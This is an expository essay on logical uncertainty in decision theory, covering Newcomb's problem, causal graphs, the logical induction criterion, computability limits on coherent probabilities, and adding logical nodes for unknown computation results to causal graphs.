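# Logical uncertainty in decision problems, and whether logical and physical facts can depend on each other in a loop

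## What it means to be uncertain about a logical fact

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the result of a calculation that someone can specify exactly but has not carried out. It matters in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given her beliefs and goals, because the unknown result is sometimes the agent's own choice or another party's prediction of it.

Suppose an observer knows which program is running on a computer with one input wire and one output wire. She can still be uncertain about what it will display, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes two ways this can happen. The input may come from a coin toss she didn't see, and since she can't work out how the coin landed by thinking, she has to look. Or the program may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. In that case she has all the information she needs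 and could find the answer by thought alone, but she hasn't done the calculation.

A logical fact is a fact that mathematics or logic alone settles, such as the output of a given program on a given input. The input has to be specified because, as Yudkowsky (2010) points out in *Timeless Decision Theory*, "multiply by 987" is an algorithm with no single output, whereas 678 × 987 is a computation with exactly one. A physical fact is a fact about the state of the world at some time and place, such as what a box contains or what a screen shows. Uncertainty about physical facts is usually called empirical uncertainty, and most practical questions mix it with logical uncertainty.

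### Why ordinary probability leaves no room for it

It would be natural to give "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" a probability of 10% and move on. The standard laws of probability forbid this. One of them is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Call the claim about the digit φ, and suppose that φ is in fact true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, since in classical logic anything at all implies a true statement. So

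Pr(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ Pr(φ).

An ideal Bayesian (a reasoner whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability) is certain that 1 + 1 = 2, so if φ is true, she must be certain of it too. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and φ gets probability 0. She can't assign φ a probability of 10% in either case. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

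One repair is to enforce the rule only after somebody has proved the implication, and Ian Hacking proposed something along these lines in 1967. That stops every mathematical truth from jumping to probability 1. It doesn't tell anyone what number to use before the proof arrives, and a decision-maker needs a number. (Logical induction, the method that gives the 2016 paper its title, is an attempt to supply one.)

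An agent who is uncertain about a digit of pi can run a program to compute it. She can't use this method to learn her own choice before she decides, because running the program that computes her choice is how she decides.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in box B if and only if the forecast was that she would one-box. Nothing she does now can change what is in box B.

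| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. So if the probability p that box B is full is the same whatever she does, two-boxing has a $1,000 higher expected payoff for every value of p.

In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time. One-boxers can then expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxers can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Both sides' arithmetic is correct. They disagree about whether p should change when the agent imagines choosing differently, and a causal graph is needed to state this disagreement precisely.

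### Causal graphs, intervention and screening off

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows join variables. Each variable gets its value from the variables that point to it, plus some independent chance. Most of this literature uses the version developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A graph of this kind can be read as a short program with one line per variable.

Yudkowsky uses a medical example with three variables: a gene, chewing gum, and death from a throat abscess. The gene makes people like gum and also makes abscesses likely. Gum itself protects a little. So arrows run from the gene to gum, from the gene to abscesses, and from gum to abscesses. His death rates are:

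| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Suppose that half the population has the gene, and that 90% of carriers chew gum but only 10% of non-carriers do. Then about 81% of chewers die of an abscess, compared with about 20% of non-chewers. Gum looks deadly to someone who only observes people, but the whole gap arises because most chewers are carriers.

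An intervention sets one variable by hand. In the program, this means replacing the line that computes "gum" with one that sets it to "chews", then rerunning everything that depends on it. In the diagram, it cuts the arrow from the gene to gum. Making people chew gum doesn't change their genes, so the gene's frequency stays at 50%, and the death rate is 48.5% with gum and 55% without. Pearl writes the probability of death among people observed to chew gum as p(death | gum), and the probability when an intervention makes people chew it as p(death | do(gum)).

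For screening off, Yudkowsky has a deliberately silly example. One gene makes people enjoy grapes and also makes them spontaneously combust, and no arrow runs between grapes and combustion. As long as nobody has tested for the gene, a taste for grapes is bad news. Once the test result is in, the grapes add nothing:

p(grapes, combustion | gene) = p(grapes | gene) × p(combustion | gene).

The gene "screens off" grapes from combustion, but only if the chance terms in the graph are independent of one another. If two variables are still correlated after accounting for everything upstream of both, the graph is missing something. Yudkowsky's case for putting logical facts into causal graphs starts from such a correlation between two distant calculators set to the same multiplication.

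The program also has to run in some order, starting from the variables that have no arrows into them. If the arrows form a circle, no line can run first. Pearl's graphs are acyclic by definition, meaning that no path along the arrows returns to its starting point.

### What each decision theory holds fixed

The decision theories in dispute share a formula. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of every outcome by its probability on the supposition that she takes that action, adds up the products, and picks the action with the largest total. The theories differ on how she should make that supposition.

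An agent who follows evidential decision theory conditions on the action, as if somebody had told her that she took it. Only what she has already observed stays fixed. The probability that box B is full moves with her choice, so she one-boxes. (In the simple version of the theory she also avoids gum, which looks like a mistake.)

Under causal decision theory, an agent intervenes on her physical act and holds fixed everything the act doesn't causally affect, including the forecast and the contents of the box. She therefore two-boxes and chews gum.

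Timeless decision theory, outlined in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009), moves the intervention from the act to the output of the computation that produces the act. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains that the agent holds fixed whatever feeds into that computation and recomputes whatever depends on its output, even things she already knows. In functional decision theory, a later related theory, the agent intervenes on the output of her decision function for her present beliefs and observations, and holds fixed everything that doesn't depend on that output.

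In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent compares whole policies, each of which specifies an action for every possible observation. To compare them, the agent always uses the beliefs it held before making any of those observations.

Timeless and functional agents both one-box and chew gum. These choices may be incoherent if the two problems have the same structure. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that problems like these do, since in each the act is evidence about something it can't affect. Yudkowsky replies that a causal decision theorist would treat the two problems differently if she could bind herself in advance. She would gladly bind herself to one-box if the offer came before the forecast, because the binding would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would have no reason to bind herself to avoid gum, since no resolution of hers would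 change her genes. I think this test shows only that the problems differ in a way an agent should care about. It leaves open what she should do once the predictor has gone. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that she would later choose differently from how she would have bound herself, and call this rational.

### A choice is the output of an unfinished computation

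The agent herself brings unknown mathematics into Newcomb's problem, which so far may have looked like a puzzle only about prediction.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of button presses would do. He therefore has empirical uncertainty but no logical uncertainty, and he never has to predict himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence, so her choice of action is itself a fact about that environment.

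If Emmy is deterministic, her choice is a logical fact once her decision procedure and inputs are given. She may know both perfectly and still not know what she will choose, because the procedure hasn't finished. When she weighs one-boxing against two-boxing, she is imagining two outputs of a single computation. One of them is as impossible as a wrong digit of pi, but she doesn't yet know which. In Yudkowsky's words, "Every imagined decision, except one, means visualizing a logically inconsistent world." He holds that this is also true of evidential and causal reasoners, and that no decision theory therefore avoids the difficulty.

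Suppose the predictor's forecast yesterday came from an exact model of Emmy. Then the forecast and her choice are both physical outputs of the same computation, so her uncertainty about what she will do is largely the same as her uncertainty about what is in box B. The connection is weaker if the model is less accurate, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it doesn't disappear. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this as a claim about evidence and still deny that it should guide her choice, because today's choice doesn't cause yesterday's forecast.

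### The question about loops

The 2009 outline recommended adding variables, called logical nodes, to a causal graph to represent the unknown outputs of known computations. In Newcomb's problem, the output of the agent's decision procedure would be a logical node with one arrow to her act and another to the prediction of that act.

In the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a commenter asked of this structure, "why would this always be acyclic?" The commenter was thinking of a circle of both physical and logical arrows, and suggested that logical arrows can point backwards in time, but had no specific example. A mixed loop is a closed path of dependence that runs through at least one logical variable and at least one physical variable.

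A loop might arise in Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. Both boxes are transparent, so what the agent sees in box B may affect her choice. Her choice seems to determine the forecast, which determines what is in box B and therefore what she sees. Whether this is a real loop or only a mistake in drawing the graph depends on exactly what the logical node stands for. Other commenters soon questioned whether an arrow can ever run from a physical node to a logical one.

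The outline listed "noncircularity" among the standard constraints that a correctly drawn graph must meet, so the theory can be used only when the graph has no loops. The outline did not show that every decision problem can meet this condition, which needs a separate argument.

In the same thread, Dai objected that nobody knew how to assign a probability even to a simple mathematical statement, let alone measure the logical correlation between two agents who are not identical. Yudkowsky answered that people reason about such things all the time, seemingly to good effect, but conceded that he had no good formal theory of how to do it.

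Putting the two gaps together, an agent or analyst who wants to use logical nodes has to:

1. give each unknown logical fact a probability before anyone has computed it;
2. place it in a causal graph and decide which arrows go in and out;
3. check the graph for loops, especially where an observation depends on both a choice and an unknown mathematical fact, or where agents predict each other;
4. work out what would follow from each action, including the ones she will turn out not to take;
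5. decide whether to act on a logical fact once she has learned it, or to keep to the policy that looked best before.

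## Assigning probabilities to facts you have not yet computed

A decision-maker betting on an uncomputed digit of pi needs to assign a probability to each possible value before she knows the digit, but under the laws of probability each must be 0 or 1. A reasoner who fully obeys these laws is called coherent. She gives probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every contradiction, and when two claims can't both be true, her probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities.

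More computing power wouldn't make her coherent. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that if a program can list a consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, the system leaves some arithmetical questions unsettled, so no program can consistently fill in all the missing answers. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that no program can compute probabilities that respect everything such a system implies.

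That leaves probabilities that nobody can compute or probabilities that are partly inconsistent. With the second option, she could start from some computable set of probabilities and try to make them more consistent by updating on each theorem when somebody proves it. Demski and Garrabrant report that this works badly. Every hypothesis in her starting set is wrong about something, and her beliefs swing wildly instead of settling down as she conditions on more true mathematics.

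Giving a false statement any nonzero probability can also seem to lead to absurd conclusions. LessWrong's wiki entry *Logical Uncertainty* describes someone who assigns a probability of 0.5 to each parity of the googolth digit of pi. One of the two parities is wrong, and in classical logic a false statement implies anything, including that she will win $1 billion by betting. So the bet seems to be worth half a billion dollars. The mistake is to treat the 0.5 she gave each of "odd" and "even" as if she had given it to "whichever parity is wrong". To use the implication, she would have to know which parity is false, and then its probability would be 0. A workable theory has to let her assign the 0.5 without letting her draw conclusions from a falsehood she hasn't yet identified.

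### Hacking's and Garber's weaker rules

The best-known argument for coherence relies on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together lose her money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti used them in 1937 to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that avoiding every Dutch book is far too strict a standard for mathematics, because the bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that his customer doesn't. If he has computed the digit and she hasn't, he can sell her an even-odds bet that is bound to lose.

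Under Hacking's 1967 rule, an implication constrains her probabilities only after somebody has proved it, so she is allowed not to know the digit. She is also allowed to be 90% sure, for no reason, that it is a 9, as long as the other nine possibilities share the remaining 10%. The statistician Leonard Savage asked for more that same year. He held that without any relevant knowledge, she should go by how often similar claims are true, which here means about 10%.

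Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal came out of a problem in the philosophy of science. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it, and they then counted it as strong evidence for his theory. A coherent reasoner couldn't have done so, because she would have known from the beginning what the theory implied. Garber therefore assigns probabilities to statements of the form "A implies B", as he would to ordinary unknown facts. His reasoner stays coherent about claims combined with "and", "or" and "not", and she must accept B once she accepts both A and "A implies B". Discovering an implication can then raise her confidence in a theory. But Garber's rules don't determine how probable she should think the implication is beforehand, or how checking similar cases should change her mind. Eells found flaws in Hacking's solution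 and in Garber's arguments. For a bettor, the main problem is that neither Hacking's nor Garber's proposal gives her a reason to assign an uncomputed fact a probability of 10% rather than 90%.

### A market in mathematical claims

In logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting argument but require only that the reasoner's probabilities be safe from betting strategies that a reasonably fast program could produce.

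"Logical Induction" treats each sentence of a formal mathematical language as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Every day the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence and must buy or sell at that price. The price of a sentence φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is her probability for φ on that day.

Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems. In the standard example, by day n it has listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. It may take an astronomical number of days to reach a proof that settles a distant digit of pi.

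Each trader is a program that receives the number n on day n and must produce a rule for that day's orders, within a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The rule can use every price so far, including that day's. For example, a trader might compare the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. It can profit this way without knowing whether φ is true.

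To tell whether a trader is winning, one has to put a value on shares that haven't paid out yet. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems proved so far and handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly. They call such a labelling a world. Let W(Hₙ) be the value in world W of everything the trader holds after day n, counting the cash it has spent or received. The trader exploits the market if the set of all values

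W(Hₙ), for every day n and every world W still possible on day n,

is bounded below but not bounded above. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of daily prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. Each share it buys after that costs 50 cents and is worth $1, so its gains grow without limit and the reasoner fails the test.

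A trader can also exploit prices on claims that can't be proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and the market prices φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The lower bound in the definition excludes a trader that profits only by staking ten times as much each round, because its possible losses are unlimited.

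*Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, still presents this criterion as one way a program could estimate what an unfamiliar program will do before it can prove anything about that program.

### Finding prices when the trades depend on the prices

This set-up is circular because the reasoner needs prices that fit the traders' orders, and the orders depend on the prices. The difficulty is acute for some sentences. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". Traders should buy χ if its price is below 50 cents, since χ is then true, and sell it otherwise, since χ is then false. A trader that follows this rule will trade whatever the price is, so no price fits its orders.

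Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring orders to be continuous, so a small enough change in prices changes an order only slightly. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must therefore do neither at some price in between.

The same idea works for many sentences at once. Take a single trader and the k sentences it might trade today. A list of prices for them is a point in a k-dimensional cube. Now adjust every price by this rule:

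new price = old price + number of shares the trader would buy at the old prices.

Sales count as negative purchases, and any result below 0 or above 1 is moved to the nearer end of the range. The rule is continuous and maps the cube to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged. At any such point, the trader can be buying only sentences priced at $1 and selling only sentences priced at $0, so it can't make a profit whatever turns out to be true.

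For instance, suppose a trader buys 0.5 − p shares of a sentence at price p. At a price of 0.3 it would buy 0.2 shares, so the rule moves the price to 0.5, where the trader buys nothing. A trader that wants one share at any price drives the price to 1.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist but gives no method for finding them. The construction therefore tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The trader's total gains then stay below $1.

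The construction only has to handle one trader, because it merges all of them into one. It goes through every program that produces orders fast enough and gives each a series of budgets. It scales down a trader's orders whenever they could lose more than the budget, then adds all the orders together, giving trader number k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Only the first n traders take part on day n, which keeps the sum finite. If any trader could exploit the prices, the merged trader could too, since it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's position and can lose at most $2 on all the others. But the prices keep the merged trader's gains below $1, so no trader can exploit the prices.

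### Patterns that run ahead of proof

Consider a sequence of claims in which the nth is "digit number A(n) of pi is a 7", where A is an extremely fast-growing function, such as the Ackermann function used by Garrabrant and colleagues. The nth claim is quick to write down, but only the first few claims can feasibly be checked.

Suppose that the price of the nth claim on day n keeps dropping below 9 cents. A trader can buy whenever this happens, holding only about one share's worth of unsettled claims at a time. If a tenth of those claims are true, the trader makes at least a cent per share on average, and its total profit grows without limit. A logical inductor's prices can't be exploited this way, so the price of the nth claim on day n must approach 10 cents as n grows. Each claim's price then moves to $0 or $1 when the theorem-proving process reaches the digit.

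The argument requires that the digits look random to every fast method. This means that if such a method picks out an infinite subsequence of the claims, even using market prices, a tenth of those claims must be true. Garrabrant and colleagues assume this about pi.

A similar argument applies to the prices of the ten claims that a digit is 0, 1, and so on up to 9. If the prices add up to $1.10, a trader can sell one share of each, pay out $1 on the one that is true, and keep 10 cents. The ten prices therefore approach a total of $1, long before anyone knows the digit. The result extends to more complicated constraints. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices approach a total of $3, even when it is hard to tell which three are true.

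Prices can also approach certainty before a proof is found. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms can't prove this in general, and running it on input n takes far more than n days. For each n, the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program to the end. By the same kind of trading argument, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however slow the program is. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who had checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results that he could reasonably believe new ones before verifying them.

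They also cover claims about the prices themselves. Suppose the nth sentence in a sequence is like χ, but has a threshold of 80 cents and is about its own price on day n. Those prices approach 80 cents so closely that no fast trader can predict which side they will fall on.

Such a reasoner is harder to judge by her track record. Suppose the claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every claim in a block says that the same distant digit is even, with a different digit for each block. The right probability for each claim is 50%. Yet after each block, either almost all the claims so far are true or almost all are false, because the latest block is much larger than all the earlier ones combined. For this reason, Garrabrant and colleagues can prove only a conditional result. Among claims to which a logical inductor assigns a probability of about 80%, the fraction that are true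 approaches about 80% if it converges at all. If it doesn't converge, it still keeps returning to about 80%.

### No guarantee for any particular day

All these results are about the long run. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits from bad prices on a finite number of days. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that the price a decision-maker uses today is reasonable.

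She can't work out how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a deadline after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. Then one could test whether a sentence is a theorem by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof and one for a price that is outside some margin after that margin's deadline. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so it is outside some small margin after the deadline and the second search succeeds. But no program can decide in general which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so no program can compute the deadlines.

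This applies to every logical inductor. The construction above is also far too slow to use, because it finds each day's prices by brute-force search. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The algorithm also offers no way to direct its effort towards a chosen question, which is a problem for someone who needs one particular digit by Friday to make a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues list this ability among the things a good theory should provide and acknowledge that their theory lacks it. They suggest that a separate program could manage the computing budget and consult a partly trained logical inductor about which other facts bear on the question, but they call this idea purely speculative.

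In practice, a bettor who gives a 10% chance to a particular value of a distant digit is still relying on ordinary statistical judgement. Logical induction adds a reason to think this judgement isn't arbitrary, because a market that kept departing from it would lose money without limit to a fairly simple program.

### The 2026 results on computable inductive logic

In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) ask how accessible fully coherent probabilities could be. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a system of inductive logic to have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a learning machine could use. Mercier and colleagues take arithmetic as the minimum for the language and computability as the ideal for the probabilities.

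Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published a framework in 1982 in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1, even if nobody can prove it. If a formula of arithmetic could define these probabilities, then "has probability 1" would define truth in arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved no arithmetical formula can do. Many uncomputable functions can be defined in arithmetic, so these probabilities are much further from being computable than those functions are.

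Mercier and colleagues trace the problem to Gaifman's condition, under which the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the numbers up to n has it. Once the axioms of Peano arithmetic have probability 1, this condition forces every arithmetical truth to probability 1 and every falsehood to 0. Logical inductors don't satisfy it. If a general claim holds for every number but the axioms can't prove it, a logical inductor's probability for the claim settles below 1, however many cases have come out true.

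The next step is to drop the condition and require probability 1 only for theorems. Mercier and colleagues show that some probabilities of this kind are "limit computable", meaning that a program can output a series of guesses that converges on the right value, although it cannot compute how close each guess is. They construct an example by going through all the sentences in order and accepting each one unless it contradicts those already accepted, in which case they accept its negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0. Averaging several such lists that start from different assumptions about empirical facts gives probabilities between 0 and 1.

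A program that gave rising lower bounds would be more useful, because then she could at least say "the probability is 30% or more". Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can do this if the probabilities must respect everything provable, and that no program can give falling upper bounds either. If either kind of program existed, another program could use it to go through the sentences one at a time, choosing each sentence or its negation so that all its choices together keep a probability above zero. It would end up with complete and consistent answers to every arithmetical question, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

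Demski and Garrabrant noted in 2019 that no program computes fully consistent probabilities. The 2026 paper shows more exactly how uncomputable they are. It doesn't discuss logical induction, but the consequences are easy to derive. The limiting prices of a logical inductor for arithmetic are coherent, so no program can compute them. They are limit computable, because each day's prices are computable and converge to them. Since the prices on any single day are computable, they can't be fully coherent. Either some theorem must be priced below $1, or the prices of some mutually exclusive claims must not sum to the price of their disjunction. This doesn't refute Garrabrant and colleagues, who never claimed coherence on any particular day.

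It does strengthen a complaint about relying on the long run. Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computable probabilities useless to finite reasoners. They grant that statisticians routinely rely on long-run results, but statisticians usually know how quickly their errors shrink as the sample grows. A defender of logical induction can reply that nobody has to bet at the limiting prices, and that the daily prices come to follow patterns well before the proofs are available. This is true, but she still can't compute when the prices will start to do this for the claims she cares about.

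For future work, Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that someone who has learned both A and that A implies B should be certain of B. This is very close to Garber's rule, and by itself it has the same gap of allowing any probability for a digit that nobody has computed.

### When to stop thinking

A decision-maker who has assigned a probability to an uncomputed fact must still choose whether to bet on it now or compute it first. Suppose a ticket costs $60 and pays $100 if a certain distant digit of pi is even, and she gives this a probability of 0.5. Buying the ticket now has an expected gain of 0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10 dollars, so she refuses. If she computes the digit first, there is a 0.5 chance that she finds it is even, buys the ticket and gains $40. Otherwise she refuses and loses nothing. Computing first is therefore worth 0.5 × 40 = 20 dollars, and she should do it if the time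 and equipment cost her less than that.

For any other probability p, she should pay up to 40p dollars to compute the digit, minus whatever she could expect to gain by buying the ticket straight away:

| Probability that the digit is even | Expected gain without computing | Expected gain if she computes first | Most she should pay to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0 | $4 | $4 |
| 0.5 | $0 | $20 | $20 |
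| 0.6 | $0 | $24 | $24 |
| 0.9 | $30 | $36 | $6 |

Computing the digit is most valuable when her probability is 0.6, the point at which she is indifferent between buying and refusing, even though she is most uncertain about the digit at 0.5.

For some calculations, she can also do a rough check first. Suppose the ticket depends on one of these, and a check would move her probability from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal chances. At 0.7 she would buy, with an expected gain of $10, and at 0.3 she would refuse, so the check is worth $5. If a weaker check would move her to 0.58 or 0.42, she would refuse the ticket either way, but the check can still help her decide whether to do the full computation. Suppose the full computation costs $18. Without the check, computing gives her an expected net gain of $2. With it, she computes only at 0.58, where the expected net gain is $23.20 − $18 = $5.20,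 and stops at 0.42. That averages $2.60, so the weak check is worth 60 cents.

In each of these cases, the average of her possible later probabilities equals her present one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor comes to satisfy a version of this for calculations: the price of the nth claim on day n approaches the market's expectation of that claim's price on a chosen later day. They also prove, roughly, that on the supposition that a claim's later price will be above 60 cents, its expected value today is at least 60 cents. A plan to wait and buy the ticket only if its price rises above 60 cents therefore looks sensible in advance. The exceptions involve claims about the later price itself. For example, a sentence stating that its own later price will be below 50 cents is false on the supposition that the price will be 50 cents or more.

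The arithmetic leaves out the effort of deciding whether to compute the digit, which also takes computation. Savage asked in 1967 for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking, and logical induction doesn't supply one. The arithmetic also ignores what the seller may know. If he has already computed the digit, he would offer this ticket for $60 only if the digit is odd, so if the decision-maker suspects that he has, the offer should lower her probability that the digit is even.

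Finally, the calculation assumes that learning the digit affects nothing except whether she buys. If a predictor has already responded to what she would do once she knew the digit, learning the digit can leave her worse off, and she may do better to choose using the probabilities she had before she learned it.

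## Adding unknown computation results to a causal graph

A reasoner who has assigned a probability to the unknown result of a computation still has to connect that result to the other things she is uncertain about, such as a display she is about to read or someone's forecast of her choice. Yudkowsky does this by giving the result its own variable in the causal graph. His argument starts from a case where a graph with only physical variables gives the wrong answer.

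### Two calculators on different planets

Two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are set to compute 123 × 456. An observer knows the exact physical starting state of each but hasn't done the multiplication. In an ordinary causal graph, each display depends only on its own calculator's starting state and independent random factors. Since she knows both starting states and has observed nothing downstream of the displays, screening off implies that any remaining uncertainty she has about one display is independent of her uncertainty about the other.

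But if she learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, she can reasonably expect the Venus calculator to show the same, even before light could have travelled between the planets. This doesn't require either calculator to affect the other. If somebody on Earth had posted copies of one letter to both planets, reading one copy would also tell her what the other said. The letters' common cause is a physical event she didn't see, but with the calculators she has already observed every physical cause and lacks only the product. Yudkowsky concludes that the product itself is the missing common parent.

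To put numbers on this, suppose she has narrowed the product down to 56,088 or 56,086 and thinks them equally likely. (She could settle the matter by noticing that 3 × 6 = 18, so the answer must end in 8, but she hasn't.) Each calculator shows the correct answer with probability 0.99 and any particular wrong answer with probability 0.001. Before she looks at either display, her probability that Venus shows 56,088 is

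0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.4955.

After she sees 56,088 on Mars, it rises to about 0.989. Without a common parent, it would stay at 0.4955.

With the product as a common parent of the two displays, the graph makes correct predictions both when someone reads a display and when someone tampers with one. An arrow from the Mars display to the Venus display would also make them correlated, but it would wrongly imply that painting 56,086 over the Mars display changes the Venus display.

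Suppose there is a third calculator, and two of the three show 56,088 while the other shows 56,086. The probability of these readings is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.001 if the product is 56,088, and 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.99 if it is 56,086. The first number is 990 times the second, so even prior odds become 990 to 1 in favour of 56,088. The reading of 56,086 cancels out one of the other two, so she is exactly as confident as she would be after a single reading of 56,088. A doctor would do the same arithmetic with three test results for one disease, so in this respect the unknown product behaves like an unobserved physical cause.

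Some people dislike placing an abstract computation above physical events in the graph. In the comments on the 2009 blog post *Decision theory*, one critic compared it to explaining why two plants look alike by calling them instances of a single "platonic plant". He preferred to relate the two physical processes directly. That is possible, but a hundred calculators would then need 4,950 pairwise links, whereas a shared node needs only a hundred arrows. The node represents something the observer doesn't know, so it doesn't have to exist anywhere. Once she has done the multiplication, she can delete it, because the displays are then independent given what she knows.

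### Rules for drawing logical nodes

The calculator case suggests how to draw such a graph for a decision problem:

1. Each logical node stands for one computation, with its input specified. Equivalent computations share a node, so 123 × 456 and 456 × 123 get one node between them, as do an agent's decision procedure and an exact simulation of it.
2. Every physical system that carries out the computation gets its own variable, with an arrow from the logical node and its own chance of error. Other physical facts, such as whether the battery is charged, can also have arrows to it.
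3. The agent conditions on what she knows about the starting state of her own decision procedure.
4. When she compares actions, she intervenes on the node for the output of that procedure. Everything downstream of the node changes with it, including the behaviour of any copies.

The first rule can be difficult to apply because no general method can determine whether two programs always give the same output. An agent may therefore fail to notice that two computations are equivalent. Matching outputs also aren't enough to justify a shared node. "2 × 4" and "the last digit of 123 × 456" both equal 8, but somebody who hasn't worked them out has no reason to represent them with the same node.

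The fourth rule is the controversial one. *Decision theory* compares three variables that an agent could set by hand: her act, the physical circuitry that produces the act, and the output of the computation that the circuitry carries out. In a graph that contains all three, arrows run from the output to the circuitry and from the circuitry to the act. Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma illustrate how setting one variable differs from setting another. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

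| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem, where the predictor scans her brain | Prisoner's dilemma against a distant copy of her |
|---|---|---|
| Her act | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Her circuitry | Takes only box B | Defects |
| The output of her computation | Takes only box B | Cooperates |

In Newcomb's problem, an agent's circuitry physically affects what the scan finds, so an agent who treats her decision as setting her circuitry can one-box without a logical node in her causal graph. Her circuitry has no physical effect on a copy who never meets or scans her. Only an agent who treats her decision as setting the output of the computation they share will treat the copy's choice as depending on hers.

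### The timeless decision theory formula

Timeless decision theory combines these rules in one formula:

argmax over A in Actions of Σ over O in Outcomes: Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

A is an action the agent might take, O is an outcome that might follow, and Utility(O) is how much she values that outcome. The agent adds up the products (Σ) and picks the action with the largest total (argmax), as in the other decision theories.

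The symbol □→ means "if this were true, that would be true". She evaluates it by intervening on the node to its left. The words after the vertical bar stand for what she takes as given about everything else, including the starting state of her decision procedure.

"This computation" is the calculation that the formula itself describes. The self-reference uses the kind of construction Gödel used to build sentences about themselves. Although the formula mentions its own output, the agent can evaluate it without already knowing that output or running the formula inside itself. She supposes that the output is "one-box" and works out the consequences, does the same for "two-box", and then actually outputs whichever did better.

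She conditions on the state in which her deliberation starts because her education, mood and genes may all affect what she decides. Given that state, these earlier influences provide no further information about the deliberation's output, so cutting the arrows into the output node loses no information.

### Newcomb's problem in a graph

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts the agent's act by running her decision procedure, with a 1% chance of error. The causal graph then has arrows from the procedure's output to her act and to the forecast.

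The forecast has a 0.99 probability of matching whichever output a timeless agent sets, so she expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing.

A causal decision theorist sets the act instead. No arrow runs from the act to the forecast, so setting the act doesn't change the probability that box B is full. If that probability is 50%, she expects $500,000 from one-boxing and $501,000 from two-boxing. Adding the output node and its arrow to her graph wouldn't change her choice, because she intervenes downstream of the output, which cuts the act off from it.

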